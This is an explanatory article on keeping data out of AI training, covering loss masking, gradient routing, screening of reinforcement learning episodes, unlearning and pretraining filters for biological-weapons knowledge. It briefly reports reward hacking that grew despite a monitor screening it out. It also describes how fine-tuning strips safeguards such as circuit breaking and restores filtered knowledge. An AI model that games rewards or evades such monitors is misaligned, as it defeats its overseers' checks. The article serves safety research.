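# Excluding Data from Gradient Updates in AI Training: Methods and Side Effects

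## How data can be kept out of a gradient update

Excluding data from gradient updates means preventing chosen material from changing an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, while the model trains on everything else. Developers may want a language model that cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, does not produce slurs or recite a stranger's phone number, or does not learn to cheat on its training tasks. Some methods delete documents before training starts, while others edit the weights after it ends.

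Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, give the usual argument for acting early. Safeguards added after a model has a capability mostly hide it, and users get around them with adversarial prompts or a little further training. Exclusion also has side effects. A model may fail to recognise or handle something because related data were missing from its training, which is called a *model blind spot*. Unwanted behaviour may also persist in forms that the developer's labels and tests do not detect. This is called *concealment*, though the term does not imply intent.

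### Next-token prediction and the gradient step

Given a stretch of text, a language model computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The Stanford textbook chapter *Large Language Models* illustrates this with the text "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. Scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

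Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model reads enormous amounts of text, needs no hand-written answers because the text already contains the next token. The loss measures how badly the model predicted that token, and equals the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If the next token is "all" and the model gave it a probability of 0.44, the loss is −log 0.44, or 0.82. The loss is zero when the probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Training then moves to the next position, using the true token regardless of what the model predicted, and averages the losses over all tokens in a batch.

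The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. A gradient update moves every weight a small distance against its slope:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient of the loss

Here the learning rate η sets the size of the step. Suppose a step could act on the four scores directly, with η = 1. The slope for each score is its word's probability, minus 1 for the correct word, which gives −0.56, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Subtracting these slopes from the scores raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.64 and cuts the loss from 0.82 to 0.45. A real step can only change the weights that produce the scores, and those weights also produce the scores for every other text.

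### Giving each token a weight

Developers can make some tokens count for more than others. With a token weight wᵢ for the token yᵢ at position i, the loss becomes

L = −[ Σᵢ wᵢ log p(yᵢ | y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) ] / Σᵢ wᵢ

where p(yᵢ | y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) is the probability of the token given all the tokens before it. The developer chooses the wᵢ, which are separate from the model's own weights. Setting them all to 1 gives back the ordinary average. Setting one of them to 0 is *loss masking*: the token drops out of both sums, so the loss no longer depends on how well the model predicted it. The token stays in the text, though, and it still appears to the right of the bar in the terms for all later tokens.

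The four-token sentence "Calling people morons hurts" shows the difference. Suppose a developer masks "morons" because they do not want a model to produce insults. The probabilities are invented.

| Token to predict | Text before it | Probability | −log p | Token weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling | (start of text) | 0.10 | 2.30 | 1 |
| people | Calling | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1 |
| morons | Calling people | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0 |
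| hurts | Calling people morons | 0.20 | 1.61 | 1 |

The loss is 1.90 without the mask, averaged over all four entries, and 1.54 with it, averaged over the remaining three. The masked loss would be the same if the model had given "morons" a probability of 0.9 or 0.0001 instead of 0.05, so its slope with respect to that prediction is zero. This sentence therefore doesn't push the model towards writing "morons" after "Calling people".

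To predict "hurts", the model converts "morons" into a list of numbers and combines these with the numbers for the earlier words. The gradient of the loss on "hurts" runs back through that whole computation, including the weights that represent "morons". If the sentence had begun "Calling people heroes", a word like "helps" would have been a better guess. Predicting "hurts" correctly therefore depends on representing "morons" as an insult, and the update trains the model to do so.

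In *Empirical Evaluation of Loss Masking to Selectively Prevent Memorization*, Kosireddy and Lucas (2025) tested whether a model learns to generate masked text and whether it learns to respond to it. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on emails from the energy company Enron. They first added an invented signature to 100 of the emails. When prompted with the signature's opening words, the model completed the rest in 100% of samples after ordinary training and in none after training with the signature masked. They then inserted a meaningless three-word phrase into 100 emails and a watermark sentence at the end of each. With the loss on the phrase masked, the model never generated the phrase unprompted, but it produced the watermark 89% of the time when given the phrase, so it had learned to respond to words it did not generate. Without masking, it generated the phrase unprompted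 6% of the time and produced the watermark 75% of the time when given the phrase. The tests used only one model of 125 million parameters, which was probably somewhat overtrained, and 100 samples per test are too few to conclude much from the gap between 75% and 89%.

Loss masking is also routine outside safety work. After pretraining, developers usually put a model through instruction tuning, which trains it on requests paired with good answers. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) multiplies the loss at this stage by 1 for tokens in the assistant's answer and by 0 for tokens in the user's text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends the same masking because the model should learn to answer, and computing a loss on the prompts wastes training signal and can lead the model to memorise them.

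### Five places where exclusion can act

A developer can intervene in the dataset, the loss on individual tokens, the gradient for some parameters, the reinforcement learning episodes, or the finished weights.

Data filtering removes documents or examples from the dataset before training, so the model learns neither to produce the text nor to read it. Filtering can also remove useful text along with the unwanted text. Kosireddy and Lucas point out that deleting an email to protect the signature throws away the rest of the email. Filtering can also miss unwanted material inside documents that look harmless. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up basic French from English web pages that quoted a few French phrases.

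Masking the token loss keeps a document in the training data but doesn't train the model to predict chosen tokens in it. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) uses this method so that a model can recognise toxic language without learning to write it. A stricter variant, which Rathi and Radford also tried, replaces the chosen tokens with a placeholder so that the model can't read them either.

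Loss masking switches off a token's own learning signal for every parameter. *Gradient masking* can be more selective, because it can restrict which parameters each piece of data updates. The model computes its predictions as usual, and the mask affects only the backward pass, which computes the gradient. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced gradient routing, in which chosen data update a designated set of parameters. The developer deletes those parameters after training, a step called *ablation*. The data still change the network, but the aim is to confine the change to the deleted parameters.

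In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers instead of predicting a fixed text. A program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. One complete attempt with its score is called an episode. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a widely used form of this, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) applied it at large scale, with 16 answers to each question and simple rules to check whether the final answer was correct. For each prompt, the model samples a group of answers, and an answer with reward rᵢ receives an *advantage*, Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards). If four answers earn 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.5, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The update raises the probability of every token in an answer if its advantage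 is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. If all the answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and, as *RePO* (2025) notes, the training signal fades, so very easy and very hard questions tend to drop out of the update without anyone excluding them.

The advantage acts much like the token weight wᵢ. *DeepSeekMath* writes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as one formula, in which a coefficient multiplies the gradient of each token's log-probability. In supervised fine-tuning the coefficient is 1, and in GRPO it comes mainly from the advantage. *Screening* means setting the coefficient to zero for a whole episode. A developer might screen out episodes in which a monitor, meaning a classifier or judge model, has flagged *reward hacking*, where the model earns its score by exploiting a flaw in the test. A penalty, by contrast, lowers the reward and so makes the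 behaviour less likely. The effect of screening also depends on whether the episode is removed before or after the group average is computed. Suppose the second answer in the example above was a hack. If the developer drops only its gradient and keeps its reward in the average, the episode still affects the update, and the other correct answer keeps an advantage of +1. If the developer removes the episode before computing the average, the other correct answer's advantage rises to about +1.4.

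The last option is *unlearning*, which means trying to remove the data's effect from a finished model, usually by further training. The developer needs examples of what the model should lose (the *forget data*) and what it should keep (the *retain data*). It is hard to tell from the outside whether the knowledge is gone or just harder to reach. One common test is to train the model on related material and see how quickly the knowledge returns (*relearning*).

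### Why a zero gradient does not freeze behaviour

A model's behaviour on a piece of data can change even when that data contributes nothing to the update. All texts share the same weights, so an update computed from one text also changes the predictions for others.

The size of this effect follows from the definition of the gradient. Let x be a text that the model trains on and x′ one that the developer has excluded. For a small step on x, the loss on x′ changes by approximately

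ΔL(x′) ≈ −η ∇L(x) · ∇L(x′)

where ∇L is the gradient and the dot means multiplying the two lists of slopes entry by entry and adding up the results. Take a model with two weights. If the gradient for the excluded text is (1, 0), the gradient for the training text is (0.6, 0.8) and η is 0.1, the loss on the excluded text falls by 0.06. The model has become better at predicting a text that it never trained on. With −0.6 in place of 0.6 it would have become worse by the same amount. Only when the sum is zero does the excluded text stay put, and masking does nothing to bring that about.

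A finer version of the formula separates the influences. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) sets it out, following earlier work by Ren and Sutherland:

Δ log p(y | x′) ≈ −η A(x′) K(x′, x) G(x, y)

G is the push that the training example gives to the model's scores, K measures how similar the two inputs are in terms of the weights they depend on, and A converts changes in scores into changes in log-probability. Excluding a text removes the G that training on it would have produced, but not the K that links it to the remaining texts. In an experiment with images of handwritten digits, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) found that K was relatively stable throughout training, so inputs that influence each other early on can be expected to keep doing so. The formula omits second-order effects in η, and in a language model it applies directly only to the first token of an answer, because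 the context for each later token includes the answer so far.

Instruction tuning gives the user's text a token weight of zero, so it can be used to test directly what happens to text left out of the loss. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues, 2025) compared the probabilities that Gemma, Mistral and Llama models gave to prompts before and after ordinary instruction tuning. The prompts became less likely in all three families, although the loss never included them. The paper also reports the reverse experiment, in which the loss covered only the prompts and the answers had zero weight. Models tuned this way on a large and varied dataset still improved on four of five benchmarks, including a test of following instructions. With smaller datasets, the gains appeared mainly on that test.

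Something similar happens in reinforcement learning. In *Steering RL Training*, an experiment with coding problems, a perfect monitor screened out every successful reward hack. The rate of hacking still rose to 0.9%, apparently because training kept reinforcing related behaviour in the remaining episodes.

### Four questions for every case

Developers may exclude a topic, a word, a style of behaviour or a way of earning reward, and this choice determines how much related data remains. In instruction tuning, they exclude the user's half of the conversation.

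Unwanted data has to be labelled before it can be excluded. Instruction tuning is unusual because the chat format already records who wrote each token. For a dangerous document or a reward hack, the label has to come from a person, a list of keywords, a classifier or another language model. All of these mislabel some data. Because of this *label noise*, the filter misses some of the unwanted data and discards some harmless data.

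The model may still have learned the excluded material from fragments that the labels missed, or inferred it from neighbouring data. It may also have changed through the shared weights alone, as the falling probability of the prompts shows.

Even ordinary prompt masking seems to lower benchmark scores. Chatterjee and colleagues trained 525 models with different token weights for prompts and answers, covering 15 combinations of model and dataset. The standard setting, 0 for prompts and 1 for answers, never gave the best average score, and the best setting beat it by about 6.5% on average. Some of that margin is an artefact, because they picked the best of 35 settings for each combination using the same benchmarks that measured the gain. The lower scores may also come partly from giving the answers full weight, since a prompt weight of zero was still the best choice in 32 of the 75 combinations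 of model, dataset and benchmark.

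## Removing documents about biological weapons before training

Web pages and scientific papers that could help someone build a biological weapon carry no label, so a developer who wants to exclude them must first find them among hundreds of millions of other documents.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, built a filter for documents about biological weapons and trained language models from scratch with and without the documents it removed. The work, first released in August 2025, came from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. It concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and change. A company that runs a model on its own servers can check what users ask and what the model answers, but it loses that control when it publishes the weights. A few hundred steps of further training are then usually enough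 to remove safeguards added after pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues expected it to be much harder for an attacker to teach a model a subject it had never learned.

### A keyword list and a classifier

The filter needed examples of what to remove, which O'Brien and colleagues took from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, a public test of knowledge that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The biology part of WMDP comes with 24,453 papers on such topics and 66,360 papers on general biology.

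The first stage needs only a text search for keywords. The language model Llama 3.3 70B went through 15,231 of the weapons-related papers and listed scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary text, then rechecked each term individually. O'Brien and colleagues kept a term only if these papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences in the labelled biology papers, which left 6,178 terms. A document with fewer than two of the terms passes. About 92% of the web documents passed at this stage.

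The remaining documents can go to a second stage, a small classifier based on the language model ModernBERT. Its 198,184 training examples included the labelled papers and about 60,000 web pages that Llama had classified. They also included versions of the papers that a smaller Llama model had rewritten as lectures, exams and articles, because relevant information on the web does not always look like a journal paper. O'Brien and colleagues set a very low threshold, so the classifier removes a document if it gives any part of it more than about a 1% probability of being dangerous.

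O'Brien and colleagues compared two main filters. The strong filter used only the keyword list, and removed 8.4% of the web documents and 9.4% of the documents in a shorter final stage of pretraining. The weak filter treated the web documents the same way but added the classifier in the final stage, where it removed 5.0%. They replaced the removed documents with ones that had matched the keyword list but passed the classifier, so that the training data still contained a similar amount of science.

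Using both stages on all the data adds 0.83% to the computation needed for training. Llama used about two-thirds of that to write and label examples, and this part need not grow with the size of the model being trained.

### What the filtered models knew

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from web pages, and the last 50 billion came from a mixture with more scientific and question-and-answer text. The filtered models trained on some documents more than once to reach the same total.

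WMDP offers four answers to each question, so guessing at random scores 25%, but always picking the longest answer scores 46%. Three other language models chose the right answer to 405 of the 1,273 biology questions without seeing the question, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped those 405. They also used a second format, answer completion, which hides the list of options. The model computes how probable each answer is as a continuation of the question, and the most probable one counts as its choice.

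| Training data | WMDP biology, multiple choice | WMDP biology, answer completion | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

MMLU, one of the four general tests, covers 57 subjects. On questions about the filtered material, both filtered models scored about as well as random guessing when they had to complete the answer, but nine or ten points above chance on multiple choice. The score above chance may come from knowledge in documents the filter missed or from skill at multiple-choice tests, since removing the questions that are easiest to guess doesn't remove every clue from the options.

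Unfamiliarity with the test format does not explain the drop. When O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered and the weakly filtered model further on nearly 99,000 documents of multiple-choice questions, both gained about two points and the gap between them stayed the same.

The filters did little damage to general scores. The strong filter lowered the score on MMLU, which includes some biology, by 1.7 points. The weak filter's higher average comes almost entirely from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, so the higher average is weak evidence that filtering improves a model.

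### Teaching the knowledge back

To test relearning, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the weapons-related papers from WMDP, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. This was a demanding test because WMDP's questions were written using the same collection of papers.

The researchers ran the same attack on an unfiltered model protected by *circuit breaking*, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to scramble its internal activations when a forbidden subject comes up. Before any attack, circuit breaking lowered the multiple-choice score more than filtering did. After fine-tuning, filtering lowered it more, and the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as existing safeguards like circuit breaking. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles made circuit breaking ineffective, but it did not change the filtered models' scores.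 The Wikipedia text presumably taught the model little about the forbidden subject, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights after circuit breaking.

Accounts differ on how much of the knowledge returned in the filtered models. O'Brien (2026), in posts on the forum LessWrong, writes that their score rose but stayed "well below" that of the unfiltered model. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) cites the same experiment as showing that up to 10,000 fine-tuning steps recover the lost performance, and puts the computing cost at less than $100. The two accounts may be using different baselines, because the unfiltered model can be measured before or after the same fine-tuning.

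In either case the barrier is low in absolute terms. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could run several thousand. They expect good training data to be harder to get, and point out that WMDP's papers and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce. A side experiment supports this: models fine-tuned on 80,000 documents that the classifier had rated most likely to be dangerous learned less than they did from the same number of tokens of WMDP papers. But an attacker who already has a suitable collection would not have to pay to produce one.

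O'Brien and colleagues also tried to strengthen the protection from filtering by adding false biology to the training data. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the WMDP papers with either subtle or glaring errors. The false papers gave no clear protection beyond filtering, and they often raised the filtered models' scores on the test. The researchers suspect that biological text, whether true or false, made the models better at exploiting clues in the questions.

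### Dangerous information in the prompt

Filtering keeps facts out of the weights, but a user can supply them in the prompt, and a model with a search tool can look them up. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 new questions based on the abstracts of WMDP papers. The closed-book version included only the question, while the open-book version also included the abstract, which contained the answer.

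The filtered models did well on the open-book version, as did the unfiltered model. This is unsurprising, because a model learns to read a passage and answer questions about it from all the remaining text. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it fail many of the open-book questions too. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers fine-tuned the model and then gave it the abstracts.

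The test covers an easy case, because O'Brien and colleagues asked for questions that a layperson could answer with the abstract in hand. It doesn't show whether a model with no background in a subject could make sense of a scattered technical literature, or whether a filtered model would notice that a passage was dangerous. The models had no instruction tuning and so had not learned to refuse anything, but failing to notice danger would matter once a developer trains the model to refuse.

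How much the open-book result matters depends on how much a model helps someone who already has the information. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues argued that it would often help little, because a person with a search tool could use the tool directly. O'Brien has since changed his mind. He writes that he can program but still gets a great deal of help from AI agents that run his experiments around the clock. Someone who already has dangerous documents could benefit from a capable model in the same way.

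He now thinks that filtering alone is insufficient for open-weight models and worries that the paper gave "a too rosy picture". His co-author Stephen Casper sounded more confident in an early University of Oxford statement, saying that the filtered model had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after attempts to train it further.

### Anthropic's experiment

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), published the same month, describes a similar experiment at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The researchers wanted to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

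Chen and colleagues tried several kinds of classifier. The simplest counted the names of dangerous substances and similar terms. Another compared two language models, one of them specialised in harmful text, and flagged documents that the specialised model predicted much better than the other did. The two best were language models that checked documents against a written description of harmful content. One was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with the description, and the other was a much smaller model that the researchers had fine-tuned on labelled examples.

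The researchers had no labeled documents for comparing the classifiers, so they had Claude write some by answering dangerous questions from WMDP and harmless science questions from MMLU. They then scored each classifier by F1, which combines the share of harmful documents it catches with the share of documents it flags that are actually harmful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.96 and the small model 0.94, where 1 is perfect.

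Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole training set, so Chen and colleagues had the small model scan everything and tried Sonnet as a second check in one version. The second check made the filter worse, and models trained on the resulting data did slightly better on the harmful questions than models trained without any filter. They suggest that real documents differ from the synthetic ones they had used to rank the classifiers. A good score on synthetic documents did not reliably predict how the filter would work on real data, and the problem became clear only after a model was trained.

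They settled on the small classifier alone. For each test they trained two models from scratch on the same number of examples, one with filtered data and one without. At the threshold they chose, accuracy on the harmful questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. The 33% reduction that they report measures this fall against the part of the score that exceeds random guessing:

1 − (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 1 − 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.33

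Each accuracy has a margin of 0.4 points, so the reduction could be from 25% to 41% with both margins at their extremes. On multiple-choice questions, the same calculation for *Deep Ignorance* gives a reduction of 42% for the strong filter and 50% for the weak one, though the questions and models differ. Anthropic's unfiltered model also scored less than nine points above chance, so its accuracy had less room to fall.

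At that threshold, Chen and colleagues found no significant drop in performance on prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge, or ordinary chemistry and biology. Ordinary chemistry and biology are most at risk, and they suffered most when the filter was set too aggressively. The study did not test whether the model could relearn the removed information or use it when it was supplied in the prompt.

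### How labelling errors add up

Dangerous documents are rare, so even a small error rate on harmless documents produces far more false alarms than correct detections. Suppose a corpus holds 100 million documents, of which 100,000 are dangerous, and a keyword list flags 98% of the dangerous documents (its *recall*) and 8% of the harmless ones. A classifier then reviews the flagged documents and confirms 90% of the dangerous ones and 5% of the harmless ones.

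| | Keyword list alone | Keyword list, then classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous documents removed | 98,000 | 88,200 |
| Dangerous documents missed | 2,000 | 11,800 |
| Harmless documents removed | 7,992,000 | 399,600 |
| Share of removed documents that are dangerous | 1.2% | 18% |

The classifier keeps 7.6 million more harmless documents, but the number of dangerous documents it lets through is nearly six times as high. Changing its threshold reduces one type of error and increases the other. Which setting is better depends on how much a model can learn from the few thousand dangerous documents that get through, which the table doesn't measure.

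The false alarms also fall mostly on related subjects. O'Brien and colleagues tested their keyword list on labelled documents, nearly all of them scientific papers or rewritten versions of papers. It caught 98% of the weapons-related ones, and 58% of its alarms were correct. Weapons-related documents made up more than 40% of the test set, so these figures mean that the list flagged about half of the harmless documents, most of which dealt with ordinary biology. The share of correct alarms would be much lower on the web as a whole, where weapons-related documents are surely far rarer.

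According to earlier work on data cleaning that Rathi and Radford cite, unwanted words also often appear in otherwise harmless documents. This is one reason to filter individual tokens instead of whole documents.

Biology may still be a favourable case for filtering. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for precise scientific facts, because a model can learn them only from a small share of its documents. Behaviours such as rudeness do not depend on such facts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise concludes that filtering seems more effective against broad areas of knowledge than against narrower behaviours.

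### Models of genomes and proteins

Evo 2 is an open-weight model trained on genomes instead of ordinary text. Its developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi. According to Maiwald and colleagues, other researchers later fine-tuned Evo 2 on such genomes and improved some of the capabilities that raise safety concerns, so the exclusion did not fully withstand further training. The researchers had no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so they could not measure how much capability the exclusion had removed or what share of it fine-tuning restored.

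Maiwald and colleagues ran the missing comparison on protein models, training five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and left their predictions for other proteins almost unchanged. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size, because the unfiltered models improved faster. Fine-tuning on the removed data restored nearly all of the lost performance at every size with a modest amount of computing, although larger models needed more. The tests measured how well the models predict properties of proteins, which is only indirect evidence of their ability to cause harm, and the researchers trained only one model for each setting.

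Rathi and Radford found the same trend with size in language models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, and Roland and colleagues reported it in 2026 for models of up to 5 billion. These results suggest that filtering becomes more effective as models grow, at least in this range. But a far more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from the remaining data.

### What developers report

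Several companies say they filter their training data, but few describe how. According to the *gpt-oss* model card, OpenAI filtered the data for these open-weight models for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", and reused the CBRN filters from its earlier model GPT-4o. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) adds that OpenAI cut several biology datasets roughly in half. OpenAI's *GPT-5* card describes filters for personal information and for harmful or sensitive content, including sexual material involving minors.

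Anthropic (2026) mentions "deduplication and classification" of training data in its summaries of Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, but doesn't explain what the classifiers look for. Whatever the classifiers removed, Anthropic treats all three models as able to significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It relies on other safeguards, including automated filters that block requests for such help. In an article on removable knowledge, Anthropic calls data filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces one model with a fixed set of capabilities.

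Other developers mainly filter different material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for explicit content and personal data, and leaves more tailored detection of individual harms for later.

O'Brien and colleagues reviewed leading developers' disclosures and found no precise account of what any of them had filtered, how much they had removed or how they had checked the result. A researcher quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) blamed the lack of detail on competition and fear of copyright claims. The omission matters more when a company uses filtering to defend an open release, which the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) says developers have sometimes done.

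Data removal has also been tested on a far larger model, though for hacking rather than biology. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced that it had reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). The model has roughly 3 trillion parameters, more than 400 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and Moonshot planned to publish its weights. The company removed cybersecurity-related data from the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on Reuters. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures, but it still outperformed the company's previous model. O'Brien considers the result weak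 and fears that headlines about reduced hacking ability will hide how small the reduction was.

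## Masking the loss on individual tokens

Filtering out whole documents keeps dangerous material out of a model's training input. With loss masking, the masked tokens stay in the input, which helps if the model must recognise the material but is a drawback if it should learn nothing about it.

### Reading toxic text without learning to write it

Wang and colleagues call their version SLUNG, short for Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate. Companies increasingly use language models to moderate content, and a moderator has to recognise abuse without producing it. In SLUNG, a classifier first marks each token as high-risk or low-risk. Low-risk tokens get the ordinary loss. For high-risk tokens the researchers tried two treatments. Masked SLUNG sets the token weight to zero. Unlikelihood SLUNG penalises the model for expecting the token, with a loss of

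−log(1 − p)

where p is the probability the model gave it. If the model gives "morons" a probability of 0.05, the penalty is only 0.05, but at a probability of 0.9 it is 2.30. Unlikelihood training pushes the model away from the word, while masking merely stops pushing the model towards it.

The researchers started from a nearly finished version of OLMo 1B, an open model whose developers had already removed most toxic text from its training data. They repeated the last 4 billion tokens of its training, replacing some documents with 212 million tokens of Reddit posts that had failed the toxicity filter. The classifier, which scores whole sentences, rated 97 million of these tokens as not toxic and 34 million as definitely toxic, and was unsure about the other 81 million. Masked SLUNG masked both the toxic and the doubtful sentences. Unlikelihood SLUNG penalised only the definitely toxic ones,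 because penalising doubtful sentences had slightly damaged the model.

Wang and colleagues used three models for comparison: one trained on no Reddit posts, one trained on only the harmless sentences from the posts, and one trained on all the posts with the ordinary loss. To measure generation, they had each model continue 2,000 prompts and scored the continuations with an automatic toxicity rater. To measure recognition, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activations, to tell toxic comments from harmless ones.

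The model trained normally on all the data produced by far the most toxic text. The model trained without Reddit posts produced the least, but the probe was least accurate at identifying toxic comments from its activations. Both SLUNG models produced much less toxic text than the normally trained model, and the probe was most accurate on their activations. The same pattern held after instruction tuning. Masking did not suppress toxic text completely, though. In a smaller experiment with up to 320 million toxic tokens, the masked model's output became somewhat more toxic as the number of toxic tokens grew, but much less so than with ordinary training.

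Performance on other text suffered little. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, was about 10.8 on the kind of text OLMo is usually trained on for every model trained on Reddit posts. On harmless Reddit text, it was 17.1 with masking, 17.4 with ordinary training and 17.9 with the unlikelihood loss. Penalising toxic sentences seems to have made the model worse at predicting harmless sentences that resemble them.

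### Learning facts without names

Wang and colleagues also considered copyright, where a developer might want a model to know about a protected work without reproducing it. To simulate this case, they used TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors, and treated the authors' names as the high-risk tokens. They fine-tuned OLMo 1B on the answers alone, then asked it the questions and had GPT-4o judge the replies.

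| Training | Replies containing an author's name | Fully correct | Partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 57.5% | 3.5% | 15.5% |
| Ordinary loss | 34.3% | 28.2% | 51.4% |
| Names masked | 4.1% | 20.8% | 44.0% |
| Names penalised | 1.5% | 22.3% | 43.6% |

The original model often used the names because it copied them from the questions. After masking, the model mostly wrote "he" or "she", even though nothing in its loss had discouraged the names. This is probably because all the remaining training signal favoured other words, and the shared weights carried this over to places where a name would have appeared. The masked model gave about a quarter fewer fully correct answers than the normally trained one, but far more than the original.

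This is a weak test of copyright protection because the researchers masked only the names, and the models learned the rest of the answers with the ordinary loss. When asked how critics had received one author's books, the model trained with penalised names repeated a long phrase from the training answer almost word for word. A copyright holder would probably object more to the copied sentence than to the name. Preventing the copying would require masking the sentence itself, which would leave the model fewer words from which to learn the facts.

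### What a masked token still teaches

According to Wang and colleagues, a model must understand a toxic word to learn to predict the harmless words after it. The toxicity experiment tests this fairly cleanly. The masked model and the model that read only harmless Reddit sentences trained to predict the same kind of text, but the masked model read toxic sentences in between. The harmless sentences alone did not improve recognition, so the masked model's improvement probably came from reading the toxic ones.

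"Forced to understand" is still too strong. The loss on later words rewards the model only for features of the toxic word that help predict them. The probe shows that the activations contain information about toxicity, but training the probe took 8,000 labelled comments. The result doesn't show that the model would use that information to refuse a request.

Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, examined more directly what a model learns from a token it reads but does not have to predict. They replaced about 10% of the words in a training set with wrong ones, in the context the model reads, the targets it has to predict, or both. Randomly chosen wrong words did more harm in the targets than in the context, but plausible ones chosen by a small language model did more harm in the context, because the model being trained learned to rely on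 these misleading words when predicting what came next.

The researchers then masked the loss on exactly the plausible wrong words and left them in the text. This repaired none of the damage, and in GPT-2 it made the result slightly worse, perhaps because the mask also removed a tenth of the training targets. Keeping the loss and flagging each wrong word in the input repaired about 40% of the damage. A developer who masks a misleading passage therefore cannot assume that the model will learn nothing from it. In SLUNG this continued learning was intended. For a false statement it could be a drawback, since the text that follows may teach the model to treat the statement as true.

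### Finding the medical words

Rathi and Radford wanted to remove a whole subject, so any understanding of it that remained was a drawback. Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a substitute and tried to remove it while keeping biology. They counted symptoms, treatments, human physiology and viruses as medicine, but not psychology, public health or non-medical biochemistry.

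Labelling individual words by hand would have been very slow, and a word like "virus" can refer to medicine or to computer security. Rathi and Radford instead derived their labels from the activations of another language model, Gemma 2 9B. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into thousands of separate features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. Claude models described each feature and picked out the roughly 600 related to medicine. A token counted as medical if it activated at least two of these features very strongly. The label then spread to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one of them, so that it covered a whole phrase like "insert the catheter", not just the last word.

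Running this procedure on the whole training set would have taken too much compute, so the researchers used it to label a sample and trained a less compute-intensive classifier to imitate the labels. The classifier combines two small language models, one reading left to right and the other right to left, so that it can use the words on both sides of a token. On web pages it reached an F1 score of 0.89, compared with 0.81 for a general-purpose model with more parameters.

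The labels show that a document filter would miss medical tokens and discard non-medical ones. About 77% of the documents contained at least one medical token, but a classifier for whole documents flagged 18% as medical. Only half of the tokens in the flagged documents were medical.

Rathi and Radford compared loss masking with the stricter variant, which they call removal and which replaces each medical token with a placeholder. In the earlier example, a model trained with loss masking predicts "hurts" after "Calling people morons", while a model trained with removal predicts it after "Calling people" and a blank. Removal makes the text less coherent, but it prevents the model from learning what the hidden word means from the words that follow it.

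They trained models with 521 million parameters at many classifier thresholds, removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens. At the same loss on medical text, models trained with token filtering predicted biology text better than those trained with document filtering. After either kind of filtering, their instruction-tuned models with 1.8 billion parameters scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Scores in other sciences and in the humanities did not noticeably change, but token filtering slightly lowered the score in biology, the subject closest to medicine.

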